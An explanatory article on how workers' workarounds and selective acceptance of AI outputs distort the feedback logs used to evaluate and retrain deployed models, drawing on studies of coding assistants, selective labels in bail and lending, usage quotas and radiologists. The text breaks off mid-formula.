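# How workers' workarounds and selective acceptance of AI outputs bias the data used to evaluate and retrain deployed models

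## What the feedback data of a deployed model contain

Organisations that deploy an AI model usually record what people do with its outputs. Feedback data are these records, together with records of what happened afterwards, which the organisation uses to evaluate or retrain the model. For example, a code editor stores whether a programmer accepted a suggestion. A bank stores the model's score for an applicant, the loan officer's decision and, if the bank made the loan, the repayments.

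Feedback data cost little and come from real work. Managers use them to judge a model, and engineers use them to train its successor. But workers affect what the data contain, partly through workarounds and partly through selective acceptance. A workaround is a way of getting work done that departs from the system's intended use, such as redoing a task by hand. Selective acceptance means accepting some outputs and not others for reasons that may have little to do with whether the outputs are correct. Even data free of both would lack much of what an evaluator needs.

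### The path of one record

An insurance company might use a model that reads each new claim form and the customer's history, then outputs "pay" or "refer". A worker opens the same claim, can see the model's output, and makes the final choice between the two. If the worker chooses "pay", the company settles the claim and nobody looks at it again. If the worker chooses "refer", an investigator establishes whether the company owed the money.

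The office's software writes one line per claim, with the facts on the form, the model's version, the model's output and the worker's decision with the time of each, and the investigator's finding if there is one. The software counts a decision that matches the output as an acceptance and one that differs as an override.

If the model outputs "refer" for a flooded-kitchen claim and the worker pays it, the software records an override. The worker may have decided from the file without reading the output, or may have read it, telephoned the customer and heard a convincing account. The record is the same in both cases and doesn't include the phone call. Because no investigator visits the kitchen, nobody finds out whether the model had good reason to flag the claim.

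*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) diagrams how such records arise. X stands for the recorded facts, which both the model and the worker can use, and Z for what only the worker knows, such as the tone of a phone call. The worker's decision depends on both X and Z, while the model's prediction depends only on X. The diagram also separates Y\*, the result people care about, from Y, the stand-in that ends up in the data. In the claims office, Y\* is whether the company owed the money and Y is the investigator's finding, which can be wrong. In a court, Y\* might be whether someone committed a new crime and Y whether the police arrested them again.

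An outcome here means what happened or proved true in a case, established independently of the model and the worker's opinion. A worker's acceptance of an output is therefore not an outcome, though dashboards often treat it as one.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

Coding assistants have the best-documented logs. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called Clover and had 55 first-year programming students use it on an exercise. Clover logged when it generated and displayed each suggestion, how long the student waited before acting, and which of five things the student did: press Tab and keep the suggestion, type the same text by hand, press Tab and then edit, press Tab and then delete, or ignore the suggestion.

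The distinctions matter a great deal to the acceptance rate, the share of outputs shown to workers that they accept. The average student kept 17.1 suggestions after pressing Tab, typed out 1.3, edited 17.7, deleted 0.6 and ignored 36.3, which makes 73 in all. Hutchison and colleagues count an edited suggestion as a rejection and a typed-out one as an acceptance, and on these averages their definition gives an acceptance rate of about 25 per cent. A tool that simply counted presses of Tab would arrive at about 48 per cent for the same students doing the same work. (Clover slipped in some deliberately wrong suggestions, so neither figure is a guide to ordinary use. The gap between them is purely a matter of definition.)

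Commercial logs tend to be coarser. GitHub publishes definitions of the fields it logs for Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions in the editor. These fields include prompts sent, outputs generated, acceptances, lines suggested and lines added. Clicking the Copy button counts as an acceptance, but selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C does not, so programmers who copy that way appear to reject code they are using. The prompt count goes up by one whether the programmer is asking for something new or repeating a request. None of the per-user fields shows whether the accepted code was correct.

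Some companies record more about what happens to each suggestion. The industrial log used in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) records the share of each suggestion that the developer kept and any edits made before the next suggestion. Chat products often add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which collect explicit opinions, but only from people who click them.

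Feedback logs almost never record why a worker rejected an output. A rejection looks the same in the log whether the output was wrong, came at a bad moment or went unread. The time taken to reject an output helps somewhat to tell these cases apart. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently blind dismissals, and the study counted them separately. That cut-off comes from one code editor, and an office where people read claim files would need its own.

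The data also omit work done outside the tool and sometimes work done inside it. GitHub warns that network conditions, proxy configurations and a user's own settings can stop activity data from reaching it, and its usage metrics exclude Copilot chat on its website and use of its mobile app. When a worker's later steps are recorded, the record is often in another system. *RECAP* (2026), which describes a platform for studying AI-assisted programming, reports a typical problem, which is that chat logs and code histories share no identifiers. A transcript may therefore show that someone inserted code into a file, while the code history doesn't show which change that was. The platform has to guess the link by comparing the text of the two within a window of time. For *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025), researchers joined a month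 of Google's editor logs to the logs of one AI feature and had to drop many data points because the two sets of logs differed in their level of detail.

### Monitoring, comparing and retraining

How much these gaps hurt depends on what the organisation wants to do with the log.

Monitoring tracks change, so the absolute level of a metric matters little. GitHub, for example, suggests that managers who ask whether developers trust Copilot's output look at trends in the acceptance rate. A count that misses every copy made with Ctrl+C can still reveal a change, provided it misses about the same share each month. Monitoring therefore depends on stable definitions and coverage, and a change in workers' habits can disrupt both even when the model stays the same.

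To compare two models, an evaluator needs to know which model produced each output and that both faced similar cases, which in practice means assigning cases to them at random. GitHub does this with its completion models. Its engineers originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. They now also compare models on "accepted and retained" characters, which requires a log that tracks the text after the programmer accepts it.

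A model that has not been deployed is harder to compare. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that an evaluator can run the new model on old cases to see what it would have recommended, but cannot observe how workers would have responded to those recommendations. Logs do not show, for example, how a loan officer would have decided with different advice on the screen.

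Retraining demands the most of feedback data, because the model will learn whatever the label measures. The code editor Cursor trains its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, directly on what users accept and reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the principle with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. The model therefore does best to show a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance at more than 25 per cent. Correctness affects the reward only by making users more likely to accept the suggestion.

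The method also needs fresh data. Its mathematics holds only for suggestions made by the model being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Last year's log can show trends but is of little use for this training. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. The model improved on the target the company set, but these figures don't show whether the code got better.

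### Selective labels

An organisation needs data on outcomes to know whether its model is right, and not just whether people take its advice. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named a problem with such data. Labels are selective when an outcome is known only for cases that a person or model decided in a certain way.

Bail is the standard example. If a judge releases a defendant, the court later learns whether that person returned for trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a defendant held in jail cannot, by definition, fail to appear, so the court never learns what that person would have done if released.

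Write D = 1 for the decision that allows the outcome to appear (release, in this case), X for the recorded facts and Y for the outcome. The model's users want P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the facts. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on the observed cases estimates something else, P(Y | X, D = 1): the chance of the outcome among people with those facts whom a judge chose to release. The two are related as follows:

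P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, D = 1) × P(D = 1 | X) + P(Y | X, D = 0) × P(D = 0 | X)

The records can supply every term on the right except P(Y | X, D = 0), the chance of the outcome among those the judge held. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 60 of them, based partly on how they behave in court, and 12 of those released fail to return. The model learns a risk of 20 per cent. If 16 of the 40 in jail would also have failed to return, the true risk across all 100 is 28 per cent, but no one could detect the difference from the data.

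In lending, missing outcomes can far outnumber observed ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans from 390,644 applications, and 8,644 of those borrowers (16 per cent) defaulted. There is no repayment to observe for the other 337,277 applicants. These counts alone are consistent with a default rate among all applicants anywhere from 2 per cent, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89 per cent, if none would have. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling them out requires assumptions from outside the data.

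Some kinds of case never produce an outcome. LendingClub issued no loans to applicants with a recorded credit score below 660, who made up 46 per cent of the total. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model has to extrapolate its predictions for such groups from people unlike them.

The gap also affects some disagreements between model and worker more than others. D'Amour once advised a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had made a loan that the model would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to see which was right. It had no such record for applicants the officer had refused but the model would have approved, which were the cases that mattered for extending credit to more people.

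The claims office has the same hole in a different place, since there it is referral that brings the outcome to light.

| Model's output | Worker's decision | Entry in the log | Outcome known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| refer | refer | acceptance | yes |
| pay | refer | override | yes |
| refer | pay | override | no |
| pay | pay | acceptance | no |

The office can find out that a referral was unnecessary, but not that a payment was a mistake. If the model recommends paying a bad claim and the worker agrees, the log records only an acceptance.

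### Why an outcome is missing

The reason outcomes are missing determines whether such a gap can be repaired, and statisticians distinguish three situations. The easiest to handle is when outcomes are missing purely by chance. If a computer fault erased the findings on a random tenth of referred claims, the remaining findings would still represent all referred claims, and the office's estimates would only be less precise.

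Next, the chance of seeing an outcome may depend on recorded facts and on nothing else that bears on the outcome. For example, workers may refer large claims more often than small ones but choose blindly among claims of the same size. Referred claims then differ from paid ones overall, but not within each size. The evaluator can correct for this with inverse probability weighting, which weights each observed case by one divided by its chance of being observed, so a claim with a one-in-four chance of referral counts four times. The method fails where the chance is zero, as it was for LendingClub's low scorers. Statisticians confusingly call this situation "missing at random" and use "missing completely at random" for pure chance.

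The difficult situation is when missingness depends on the outcome itself, even among cases with identical recorded facts. This happens whenever workers act on good information that the log lacks. A worker who refers a claim because the customer sounded evasive on the phone is selecting bad claims using a sign that the log doesn't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same concern about judges, who have information about a defendant that the algorithm lacks.

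Standard corrections fail when a case's true value affects whether it gets labelled. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) examines methods that supplement a small set of true labels with a model's predictions for the unlabelled cases. In one test using house prices, the researchers made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely as cheaper ones to have a label. None of the six estimators they tried remained valid, including the classical one that uses only the labelled cases.

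It is seldom possible to tell from the log whether decisions tracked the outcome itself, over and above the recorded facts. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 credit applications and knew of 169 defaults among those accepted. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-authored, had tried to measure how far the bank's decisions tracked repayment in this way. This requires a shadow variable, a recorded fact that predicts repayment but played no part in the decision. The earlier analysis used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address. Bücker found that this was almost unrelated to repayment, and that none of the other 12 characteristics on the bank's scorecard would work either. The best predictor of repayment, the credit bureau score, was also one of the strongest influences on who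 got a loan. Bücker argues that this was bound to happen, because a lender trying to avoid defaults will use any fact that predicts them.

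## Finding duplicated tasks, inflated use and withheld data

Outcomes go missing even when every worker uses a system as intended, but workarounds also distort the parts of a log that look complete. In the claims office, one worker might decide each claim from the file before opening the model's output. A colleague with a monthly usage target might run the same claim through the model three times. Another might stop typing up phone calls after hearing that managers search the notes. Each habit leaves a different trace, which is easier to recognise when the evaluator knows the motive.

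### Doing the task by hand as well

A worker may redo the AI's work by hand out of distrust, for fear of being blamed for a mistake, or because checking the output properly would take nearly as long as doing the task. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) combines these motives in a mathematical model of a worker who wants good results for little effort. The worker either does a task by hand or delegates it to the AI and then chooses how much effort, if any, to put into checking the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task.

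Write p_w and p_a for the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right, and C_w for the effort of doing it by hand. Success brings the worker a benefit b and failure a loss ℓ, so b + ℓ is at stake in each task. Delegating without checking saves C_w but replaces the worker's chance of success with the AI's. If running the AI costs the worker nothing, unchecked delegation beats manual work when

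C_w > (b + ℓ)(p_w − p_a)

In the paper's numerical example, b is 8, ℓ is 6, the worker is right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The right-hand side is then (8 + 6) × (0.75 − 0.65) = 1.4. A worker who needs 2 units of effort to do the task by hand would rather delegate it unchecked, while a quicker worker who needs 1 unit would rather do it by hand.

Checking can change that choice. Let φ(s) be the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches with checking effort s, and C_v(s) the cost of that effort. Compared with delegating unchecked, the worker gains

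(1 − p_a) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ)p_w − C_w] − C_v(s)

The AI errs with probability 1 − p_a. When workers catch an error, they can redo the task at a cost of C_w and get it right with probability p_w. Checking is worthwhile if some level of effort makes the whole expression positive.

Huang and colleagues prove that such a worker settles on one of three routines. People who are good at spotting the AI's errors delegate and check. Among people who are bad at it, those who work quickly by hand do everything themselves, and those who work slowly delegate without checking. A small change in checking skill can switch a worker abruptly from one routine to another. In the example, the worker who needs 1 unit of effort switches at the skill level where three-quarters of the maximum checking effort would catch about 35 per cent of the AI's errors. Slightly below that level, the worker does every task by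 hand, and slightly above it, the worker delegates every task. A little training, or a new version of the model, could therefore produce a sudden jump in recorded use.

The model represents blame through ℓ, the penalty for mistakes. A higher ℓ favours manual work over unchecked delegation if the worker is more accurate than the AI, and favours delegation if the AI is more accurate. In an extension of the model, workers act on their beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Those who underrate it do more work by hand, so distrust and accountability reinforce each other.

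In the model, a worker who prefers manual work can leave the AI unused, but many workplaces don't allow this. The claims software produces an output for every claim, so a worker who decides from the file duplicates the AI's work even if nobody wanted the output. Duplication can also be a form of checking. Huang and colleagues give independent recomputation as an example of the effort that deeper checks require.

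All three routines can end in a recorded acceptance, even if the output had no influence on the decision. Recording the time taken is of limited help in telling them apart. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with 38 cases read by one clinician, drawn from records of 33 clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI. A case counts as correct only if the answers on all 14 possible conditions match those of experts. The clinician alone was right in 44.7 per cent of cases, the AI alone in 36.8 per cent, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5 per cent. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI than without it. The model assumes, among other things, that the clinician always started from the AI's output. On its assumptions, checking took up over 90 per cent of the assisted time and caught only 9 per cent of the AI's errors. But a clinician who read each X-ray from scratch,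 a little faster than usual, and then glanced at the output could have produced the same accuracy and timing figures.

Researchers have little direct evidence of how often people do tasks twice, because the manual half usually happens outside the tool. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded workers' screens, which can show work that a usage log misses. They hired 48 freelancers for 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a logo, and let them use any software they liked. About a quarter of the recorded activities involved AI. Workers who fitted AI into their usual workflow were 24.3 per cent faster, but those who used it to automate the work were 17.7 per cent slower, largely because of checking and debugging. Checking an output isn't the same as doing the task again, and freelancers on a test assignment have less at stake than a claims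 handler. Still, losing time like this gives people a sensible reason to go back to manual work.

The log can also miss AI use altogether. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, studied 584 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools and counts the tokens (small pieces of text) that its engineers' coding agents send and receive. The log showed no use for 178 of them, but it doesn't cover chatbots or other assistants, so some of the 178 may have used AI every day. They were active in the seven weeks before the main study period, with a median of 65 commits (saved changes to the code) against 52 for the recorded users, a difference small enough to be chance. The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health's *Every other company already uses artificial intelligence* warns that AI use may stay hidden from a company that lacks common rules and secure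 tools, but it doesn't measure the size of that risk.

### Running queries to meet a target

Usage targets give people a reason to run queries they don't need. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the text and time of every query to measure this at a large Chinese medical-device company. The company opened an internal AI assistant to its office, sales and technical staff in March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8 per cent of them had tried it. The chief executive's office then told about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target received a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay, if they missed it again.

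By the end of June, 59.1 per cent had used the assistant at least once, but their use closely followed the rule. Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, and each of the last few working days for 7 or 8 per cent. Gong and colleagues classified 31 per cent of all queries as repeated or off-task.

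They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same employee in the same month. To find off-task queries, they gave a language model each query's text and the employee's position, branch and department, and had it classify the query as clearly work-related, weakly work-related, or personal or off-task. One off-task query asked for a groom's speech, and another asked whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. The model did not see the date, the target in force or the employee's sales, so these could not influence its choice. Three people also labelled 1,000 randomly chosen queries. The model's agreement with their majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.815, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

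The 31 per cent is only a rough measure of padding. Exact matching misses questions that someone has reworded slightly, and it wrongly counts honest second attempts after a poor answer. Workers would also have sent some of the personal queries without any target.

The company's next move gave better evidence. In July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100, because branches had reported that 200 took too much time. It announced the change in a memo and not a formal notice, and branches read the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year and 15 were still enforcing 200 in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month, using this equation:

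Y = α + λ + β × LowerTarget + ε

Y is the number of queries an employee makes in a month. α is that employee's usual level, and λ is whatever affected the whole company that month, such as a holiday. LowerTarget is 1 if the employee's branch has switched to the lower target of 100 and 0 if it hasn't, and ε is everything else. The coefficient β is the effect of the lower target. In an invented example, if queries fell by 35 per person in branches that switched and by 5 in branches that hadn't, the estimated effect would be a fall of 30 per person. The method assumes that query numbers in the two groups of branches would have followed parallel trends without the switch. Their trends were similar beforehand, and neither staff characteristics nor earlier AI use predicted when a branch would switch.

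The lower target cut use by 28.7 queries per employee a month, or 30 per cent of the average. About 90 per cent of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. The drop differed sharply between employees who had submitted 180 to 220 queries in at least one month under the old target and everyone else.

| Change in monthly queries per employee | All employees | Previously near 200 | Everyone else |
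|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −59.3 | +1.4 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −39.3 | −12.9 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 | −20.0 | +14.3 |

The employees who had been aiming for 200 also made 20 fewer queries a month of the kind the classifier counted as genuine work. Some of those queries may have been useful, but others may have been padding. A salesperson filling a quota can just as easily ask about a product they already know well, and a classifier given only the query can't identify that. The 90 per cent figure also depends on the method. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend over time, repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 73 per cent of the fall.

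Sales rose by about 7 per cent among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 per cent. Less time spent on padding is a likely explanation, but the data can't distinguish it from others, such as better use of the assistant. The researchers also couldn't observe whether anyone acted on the assistant's answers. Because every branch received the original target at the same time, the study can't isolate the effect of introducing a target.

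The evidence from the big American technology companies is mostly journalism. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran trivial tasks through an internal AI tool to climb a ranking of token use. Amazon had told them that the figures would not count in performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway. The company closed the ranking in May 2026. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in October the company published a memo calling token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity, while maintaining that AI use correlates well with results. A Meta employee built a ranking of roughly 85,000 colleagues, which was taken down after press coverage. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Meta told its engineers in September that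 it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact. A spokesperson described this as a clarification of existing policy.

None of these reports gives the share of use that was padding, and Agarwal and colleagues call the accounts of inflated use anecdotal. Their data suggest that heavy use alone is not enough reason to suspect padding. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits at JetBrains, a heavy week (the 90th percentile) used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as a light one (the 10th). In a separate staff survey, technical employees reported using agents for work such as research and planning in nearly nine out of ten of their evaluations. Such work uses tokens but may never lead to a commit.

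### Hiding or altering what the system reads

Some systems use data that people generate as they work, and people who know this can change that data. Vuori, Burkhard and Pitkäranta (2025), in *It's Amazing*, followed one such system from its introduction at a Scandinavian software firm of about 600 people. The tool used calendar entries, search keywords and internal discussions to map who in the firm knew about what. The researchers interviewed managers and employees. They also had the firm's usage statistics and the tool developers' interviews with staff, according to the Journal of Management Studies' *Unlock AI's Full Potential*.

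Vuori and colleagues sorted employees' attitudes by whether the employees believed the tool worked and whether they felt comfortable with it. The descriptions of behaviour in the table follow *Four Trust Types That Make or Break AI Projects*, an article Vuori co-wrote.

| Believed in the tool? | Comfortable with it? | Researchers' name | What employees did with their data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Full trust | Carried on as before |
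| Yes | No | Uncomfortable trust | Marked calendar events as private or described them vaguely |
| No | Yes | Blind trust | Added detail to calendars, project entries and discussions |
| No | No | Full distrust | Opted out, or planted keywords to change how they appeared |

Much of the hiding came from fear of how the firm would use the data. Even employees who thought the map was a good idea worried that the firm might one day use the data against them. Ambition was another motive for altering the data. An interview about the study, published by the French telecoms company Orange, describes employees with no special knowledge of machine learning who wrote about it often so that the tool would present them as experts.

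The map got worse as a result. One interviewee noticed that "some experts disappeared from the visual map", presumably because the tool no longer had access to their work. People who could not find the right colleague on the map trusted it less, used it less and supplied less data, and the project eventually failed.

Employees who added detail were trying to help, but Vuori and colleagues count their contributions among the causes of the decline. A map of expertise compares people. Suppose three engineers know a database equally well. One records every hour spent on it, one carries on as usual, and one marks the meetings private. A tool that counts mentions will rank the first far above the second and leave out the third, even though nobody has entered anything false. Vuori and colleagues therefore distinguish data biased by manipulation from data that became unbalanced because some people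 supplied more than others.

A qualitative study of one firm can show that employees did these things and how they explained them, and it can set out a plausible chain from fear to missing data to a failing tool. It can't show how common each behaviour is elsewhere, or how much each one contributed to the map's decline. The tool may also have been poor from the start, since one employee reported that when they tried it, "nothing worked at all". If so, distrust was a reasonable response to bad performance as well as a cause of it. Employees also had more to fear from this tool than from a model that reads insurance claims, because it profiled the people whose data it read. But a claims handler who stops typing up phone calls confines their data in the same way, which leaves less data for training the next version of the model.

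### Checks an evaluator can run

If the organisation has ever set a usage target, the easiest check is to plot the distribution of monthly queries per person and look for a spike at the target. To estimate the size of the spike, the evaluator can fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the target and compare its prediction with the actual count at the target. If the curve predicts 10 people between 200 and 209 queries and the log contains 130, the target probably explains most of the other 120. A cap on the number of queries could produce a similar spike, so a stronger test is whether the spike moves when the target changes. In Gong and colleagues' data, the spike stayed at 200 in each branch until that branch switched targets, and then moved to 100. The evaluator can use a spike to identify people who were working to the target, but not to tell which of their queries were needless.

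Repeated prompts help evaluators find duplicated tasks. Exact duplicates by the same person are easy to count. To catch reworded ones, the evaluator can convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and flag pairs that are very close. People should then read a sample of the flagged pairs to decide how close two prompts must be to count as duplicates. In routine work many legitimate prompts look alike, because a claims handler may use one template all year, so matching claim numbers are a better sign of duplication than similar wording. Agents need more care, since they resend earlier material at every step. At JetBrains, the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. The evaluator should therefore compare the instructions people typed and ignore the calls the agent made by itself.

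A duplicate may also be a legitimate second attempt. Gong and colleagues treated repeats as padding partly because they clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the target fell, even though the assistant hadn't changed. A surge at the end of the month doesn't prove padding on its own, because an accounts department has more to do then anyway. Comparing the number of queries with the number of invoices processed each day would show whether padding or a heavier workload explains the surge.

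Timing is also the best clue to manual work. If the software records when a worker opened the model's output, a decision entered before then can't have relied on it. A finished spreadsheet saved before the worker opened the output also suggests manual work, provided the two systems' clocks agree. Several queries sent within seconds, with no time to read the answers, suggest padding or an automatic script. The cut-off for how quick is too quick has to be set by observing the work in question, as with programmers' blind dismissals of code suggestions.

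Comparing teams can reveal hidden data and unrecorded AI use. For a tool that reads calendars, the evaluator can count each team's private entries, vague titles and opt-outs before and after the tool is introduced, and check its list of experts against project assignments. For an assistant, the evaluator can look for teams whose recorded use is much higher or lower than their output would suggest. Osmonbekov reports that Amazon's memo encourages managers to compare the lightest and heaviest AI users on their teams, asking why the lightest users use so little and whether the heaviest produce more. Large differences in use between individuals are normal, though. Over five weeks at JetBrains, an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th, and the heaviest users were largely the same people throughout. A sudden change in a team's use therefore deserves a closer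 look than consistently low use.

When the log contains no trace, an evaluator has to ask workers or watch them. The evaluator can draw a random sample of recent cases and ask the workers how they decided each one. If workers say they decided 30 of 200 sampled claims by hand first, the estimated share is 15 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which widens if a few workers handled most of the sample. Anonymity makes candid answers more likely, but because the JetBrains survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't match anyone's answers to their recorded use.

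Screen recording depends less on workers' memory and honesty. Wang and colleagues saved a screenshot with every mouse and keyboard action, used a language model to group the actions into meaningful steps, and checked the results by hand. A recording like this would show a claims handler working out a payment in a spreadsheet before opening the model's output. But the freelancers in their study had agreed to be recorded as part of a paid job. Employees who already mark their calendars private may well work differently while being recorded, so the evaluator needs to tell them what is recorded, who will see it and when it will be deleted.

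## Finding selective acceptance and discarded contradictions

Padding and duplicated work leave patterns in counts and timings. Selective acceptance is harder to find because each acceptance or override looks like an ordinary decision. Two claims handlers might both accept 80 per cent of the model's outputs, with one overriding its mistakes and the other overriding whatever contradicts a first impression. Their logs would look much the same, but only the first handler's overrides would help an evaluator find the model's errors.

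People may favour outputs that match their own views or their beliefs about a group of people, reject good advice to avoid looking dependent on the AI, or accept outputs without checking them. These habits produce different errors in the log.

### Favouring outputs that match one's own view

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest. A worker with this bias accepts AI outputs that agree with their own first judgement and dismisses those that don't.

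In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed over ten months how 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital dealt with AI results that agreed or disagreed with their own judgement. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. They looked at the AI's result only after forming an initial judgement, and in most cases the two differed. In chest and breast imaging, the usual reason was that the AI had marked areas the radiologist had not.

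When the AI agreed with them, radiologists in both departments moved quickly to the final report. One chest radiologist said that a result with nothing marked "puts a big smile on my face". The two departments handled disagreements very differently. Chest radiologists went back to the scan, zoomed in on the marked area, changed the contrast and compared older images. One of them found three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Breast radiologists mostly glanced at a conflicting mark and dismissed it as a false alarm. They each saw over 100 patients a day, averaged less than three minutes on each, and had years of experience with unexplained marks they considered useless.

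A log would record an override in both departments, although only the chest radiologists had regularly re-examined the evidence. The hospital lacked full follow-up on patients' health, so it is unclear whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss so much. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the AI had left unmarked, and a week later a colleague judged it benign after new images. The AI may have been right, but that reading doesn't establish the patient's long-term outcome.

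Dismissing contradictions can also be sensible. Suppose a claims handler working from the file is right on 80 per cent of claims and the model on 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 claims, only the handler is right on 24 and only the model on 14, so the handler is right in 24 of their 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent. A handler with no further evidence should therefore keep their own answer every time. Confirmation bias begins when the handler could settle the disagreement by rechecking the file but doesn't bother to, or discounts what it contains.

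Either way, the log contains the same two kinds of error. It records the 6 claims that both the worker and the model got wrong as acceptances, and the 14 that only the model got right as overrides. The acceptances are more dangerous for an evaluator because nobody has a reason to recheck a mistake that the worker and model share.

### Favouring outputs that fit a belief about a group

Selective adherence means following an algorithm's advice when it fits a belief about the group concerned and overriding it when it doesn't. A handler who thinks customers from one district cheat might accept "refer" for them and override it for everyone else.

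*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky. The racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began using risk scores, because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference between counties could arise even if every judge treated both groups alike. The difference in overrides is consistent with selective adherence but doesn't prove it, because judges may have known relevant facts that the score left out.

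De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable gap in their own study of a child-welfare hotline. After the county introduced a risk score, workers sent more of the highest-risk cases for investigation, among both Black and white children. The increase was slightly larger for white children, and neighbourhood poverty seemed to make no difference. The gap appeared in one setting but not the other, which suggests that evaluators should check for selective adherence rather than assume it.

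Selective adherence concentrates overrides, and therefore missing outcomes, in one group. In Kentucky, the missing outcomes would more often be those of Black defendants whose low scores judges had overridden. The claims office would have the opposite problem. Investigators would keep finding bad claims in the distrusted district because handlers keep sending investigators there, while the office would pay bad claims from other districts. A model may then appear to have found a real difference between customers when the difference is partly due to who was investigated.

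### Rejecting good advice to avoid looking dependent

A worker may believe that an output is probably right and still reject it, because accepting too many outputs might look like a lack of skill or effort. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as dog, clock and truck. For each image, the worker chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then keep the first answer or switch to the AI's.

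Workers earned $10 and had a chance of being hired again for $20, depending partly on a score from a personnel specialist. The specialist would see every worker's percentage of correct final answers and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, Almog also included how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again, so they had no stated reason to hide their reliance on the AI.

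| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the two answers differed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Visibility lowered both switching and final accuracy. The small difference in unaided accuracy is well within chance. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without improving them, and they didn't choose better when to switch. Visibility had much the same effect as discarding good and bad advice at random. Almog checked this by randomly cancelling 14 per cent of the switches made by workers whose reliance was private. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

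Even in private, workers used the AI too little. Its recommendations were correct for 85 per cent of the images, so a worker who adopted all of them would have been more accurate than the average worker in either group.

Almog sets out the incentive in a simple model. Let p be a worker's confidence in the first answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when p is at most κ. If the evaluator penalises reliance, the worker switches only when

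p ≤ κ − λ

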